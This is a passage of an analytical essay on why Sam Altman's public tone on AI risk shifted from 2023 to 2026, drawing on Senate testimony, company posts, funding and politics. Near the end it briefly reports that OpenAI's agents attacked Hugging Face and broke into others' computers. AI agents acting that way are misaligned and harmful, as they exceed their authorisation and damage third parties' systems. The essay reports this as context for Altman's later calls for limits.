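In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi was harsher. He found it hard not to read much of Altman's essay as "don't worry, nothing to see here", followed by a plea not to be regulated. He also quoted Daniel Faggella, who didn't expect the singularity to be gentle at all, but didn't blame Altman for what he wrote because "the incentives make it hard to say otherwise".

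A wish to reassure readers fits the essay's title and its promise that people will still swim in lakes. It fits the opening less well, because announcing that the takeoff has started is unlikely to calm a nervous reader. It also does little to explain *Reflections*, in which Altman turned towards superintelligence and admitted that this sounded "somewhat crazy". Pethokoukis only guessed that Altman knew about the Pew survey.

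Public anxiety can't by itself explain the change in tone, because the public was already anxious in 2023. Altman shared that anxiety then and later tried to soothe it. According to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), he told senators that people were anxious about how AI could change their lives, and added, "We are too."

### Money

OpenAI's need for money grew enormously over these years. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that when the company started, "we also had no idea we would need such a crazy amount of capital". Investors asked to pay for data centres would presumably rather read about abundance in the 2030s than about existential risk. A writer at Ars Technica thought many of Altman's statements seemed more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to speak thoughtfully about the future, and gave *The Gentle Singularity* as an example.

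The company's structure changed as well. In the 2023 post, OpenAI listed two protections against its commercial incentives: a cap on shareholders' returns, so that it would not be tempted to deploy something catastrophically dangerous, and a nonprofit that could override investors' interests. In October 2025, OpenAI's board chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the company had completed a recapitalisation. The nonprofit kept control and held a stake worth about $130 billion, and it would receive more if the business reached a certain valuation. The nonprofit would therefore profit from the growth of the business it was supposed to restrain.

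In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers to sell shares to the public but had not decided when to list, Axios reported in *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $852 billion in March, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026), and had since valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

All this gave Altman a motive to sound optimistic, but he had one in 2023 too. OpenAI already had a popular product and a partnership with Microsoft when it wrote about existential risk. Warnings can also attract investors, because a technology that might endanger civilisation sounds powerful enough to be worth owning. If commercial interest can explain a grim text as well as a cheerful one, it doesn't explain why Altman moved from one to the other. But OpenAI had more at stake in 2025, so a warning may have harmed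 it more than it would have two years earlier.

Altman also dampened excitement when he could have exploited it. In January 2025, he told fans to expect far less from the company than the rumours suggested, at a time when, according to Fortune (2025), he and his staff had been trying to promote their new reasoning models. This suggests he was not interested only in hype, though a careful salesman might have done the same to avoid disappointing customers a month later.

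### Two Senate hearings

Altman's two Senate appearances, almost exactly two years apart, are the clearest evidence that he adjusted his message to the politics of the day. Joe Biden was president during the first and Donald Trump during the second.

In May 2023 Altman proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported that he also wanted tests before release and more international coordination. By May 2025 he was rejecting specific proposals for regulation, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). When a senator asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

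| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the hearing | "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" | "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation" |
| Altman on the dangers | "Serious risks"; the technology could "go quite wrong" | "New risk areas" |
| Altman on government approval before release | A new agency should license the most powerful systems | "Disastrous" |
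| What Altman wanted from government | Licences, tests, global coordination | Help with infrastructure, and regulation "that does not slow us down" |

The senators had changed too. Fortune (2025) described Altman's audience at the second hearing as largely friendly and deferential. Ted Cruz, who chaired it, opened by attacking European rules, and Altman later said, "I don't want to live in Europe either." According to Tech Brew (2025), Altman called prior approval disastrous when senators asked how it would affect America's chances of winning a global race. He might have chosen a milder word at a hearing on protecting the public, but he would still have been opposing something close to what he had once proposed.

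In a comment quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who follows AI policy, guessed that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, called the change an about-face in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* and took it as further proof that the government should not trust Altman.

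On a more charitable reading, Altman may have kept all his earlier worries but come to fear losing the race to authoritarian AI more than he feared weak regulation. He told the senators in 2025 that American-led, democratic AI had to prevail over authoritarian AI, and OpenAI had already raised that concern in 2023.

Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* a month after the second hearing, and the essay repeats parts of his testimony. He told the senators that OpenAI wanted to "build a brain for the world", a phrase he used again in the essay, along with the claim about scientists' productivity. His written testimony also gives nearly the same timetable for agents, scientific breakthroughs and robots. Altman may just repeat phrases he likes, but he had already expressed much of the essay's optimism to lawmakers who wanted to hear how America would win.

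Altman also drew a different lesson from acceleration. In 2023, OpenAI followed its forecast of a quick final stage with a call for developers to slow down together. In his 2025 testimony, Altman said that the time needed to improve an AI model "keeps decreasing", and that AI systems now beat people at a new benchmark within one or two years, where they once took twenty. He then asked for more chips, energy and supercomputers.

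But the change in Washington can't have started the shift in tone. Altman was already playing down the effects of AGI at Davos in January 2024, and he published his hopeful essay *The Intelligence Age* that September, before Trump won the election. The political change probably strengthened a habit he already had.

### Did Altman become less worried?

Altman may also have meant what he wrote. OpenAI's early results with reasoning models had encouraged its researchers. By May 2025 more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, and no catastrophe had followed. OpenAI had written in 2023 that it would be "delighted" if people who thought the risks of AGI were fictitious turned out to be right.

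Altman used the same word three years later about jobs. *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (Small, 2026) reports that he told a conference he had expected AI to eliminate far more white-collar jobs by then, and said, "I'm delighted to be wrong about this." This is fairly good evidence that he changes his mind when events contradict him. The admission was reassuring, but it also meant that AI had done less than he had predicted, which someone selling AI would not obviously want to publicize.

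Years of safe deployment are much weaker evidence about superintelligence than about chatbots. Suppose someone starts out thinking two views are equally likely. One is that ordinary chatbots have a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year. The other is that chatbots are safe and only superintelligence is dangerous. After three years without a disaster, the probability of the first view falls from 50% to about 34%, and the second rises to about 66%. This person should worry less about chatbots but no less about superintelligence.

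Altman's emphasis moved in nearly the opposite direction. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he described harm from a product with hundreds of millions of users, although experience should have made him less afraid of such harm. He addressed the danger of uncontrollable superintelligence by listing "solve the alignment problem" as the first step of a plan.

Altman's essays became calmer even as he said that a fast takeoff, one of his greatest stated fears, had become more plausible. Greater confidence in alignment research might have offset this, but he reported no breakthrough in either essay. Sincere belief explains his calm about jobs and chatbots better than it explains why he stopped mentioning existential risk.

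### The swings of 2026

Altman changed tone several times within a few months in 2026, so a single motive probably doesn't explain the earlier change.

*Our principles*, from April, is mild in tone. Altman used the word "risk" once in about 1,000 words and wrote that the future "won't be all bad or all good". He mentioned new pathogens and the need to prevent catastrophic harm, but the danger he put first was that a handful of companies might control superintelligence. His remedy was to give as many people as possible access to AI. Because this was a company post, the informality of a personal blog can't explain its mildness.

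The text fits the sincere explanation, because Altman wrote that OpenAI's fear of releasing GPT-2 was "obviously in retrospect" misplaced. It also fits the commercial explanation, because he defended "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" as a step towards universal prosperity, and investors were likely to ask about that spending. The intended readers probably also included officials, since OpenAI (2026) put the same five principles at the start of its public policy agenda in June.

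Five days after that agenda appeared, Altman and Pachocki published *Built for broad benefit*. They wrote that entirely automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous", and they wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed". They used "safe" or "safety" six times in roughly 1,250 words, slightly more often than OpenAI had in 2023. OpenAI announced its draft share-listing papers the same day.

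Investors had little reason to welcome a body with the power to slow OpenAI down, which counts against the idea that Altman wrote only to please them. But a slowdown that bound every company would hurt OpenAI less than one that bound OpenAI alone, and the post also offered investors a vast market by promising "a personal AGI" to everyone on Earth. A wish to reassure readers explains more of the text. Altman and Pachocki compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America and said the human role would become more important as AI improved. Yet the first of their three goals was to automate AI research, so their objection to automating everything did not extend to the work that would speed up a takeoff.

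Pachocki may be responsible for some of the graver wording, since his own essays later that year were graver than either of Altman's 2025 essays. But nobody outside the company can tell which of them wrote which sentence.

A month later Altman was hopeful again. On the July podcast where he said humanity was in the singularity, he attacked rivals' darker visions of AI. He had a commercial reason to do so, because Anthropic was valued above OpenAI and both companies were preparing to sell shares. A hopeful message would also have suited a worried public. Years of deployment without serious trouble are a weaker explanation for his mood, because OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face.

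By September Altman was warning people again. Fortune reported that Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" as Altman and Amodei headed to the United Nations to ask for oversight. This suggests that Altman wasn't only following the political mood in Washington. Two months later, he and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence.

The attack and OpenAI's other security failures are the most obvious reason for this last change. If uneventful years had made Altman calmer, a summer of accidents could have made him more worried, which supports the view that he was at least partly sincere. But the accidents also changed what other people wanted to hear. After a company's agents have broken into someone else's computers, promising restraint reassures the public more than promising abundance. The June post came before the attack, though, so Altman was willing to discuss slowing down even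 when he had no accident to explain.

Altman's audience probably had the most influence on which dangers he mentioned, while the accidents of 2026 affected what he feared. These influences would be easier to separate if OpenAI's shares were publicly traded and its agents had caused no trouble for a year. Altman would then have little to gain from asking for limits, and anyone who doubts his sincerity could see whether he still asked for them.
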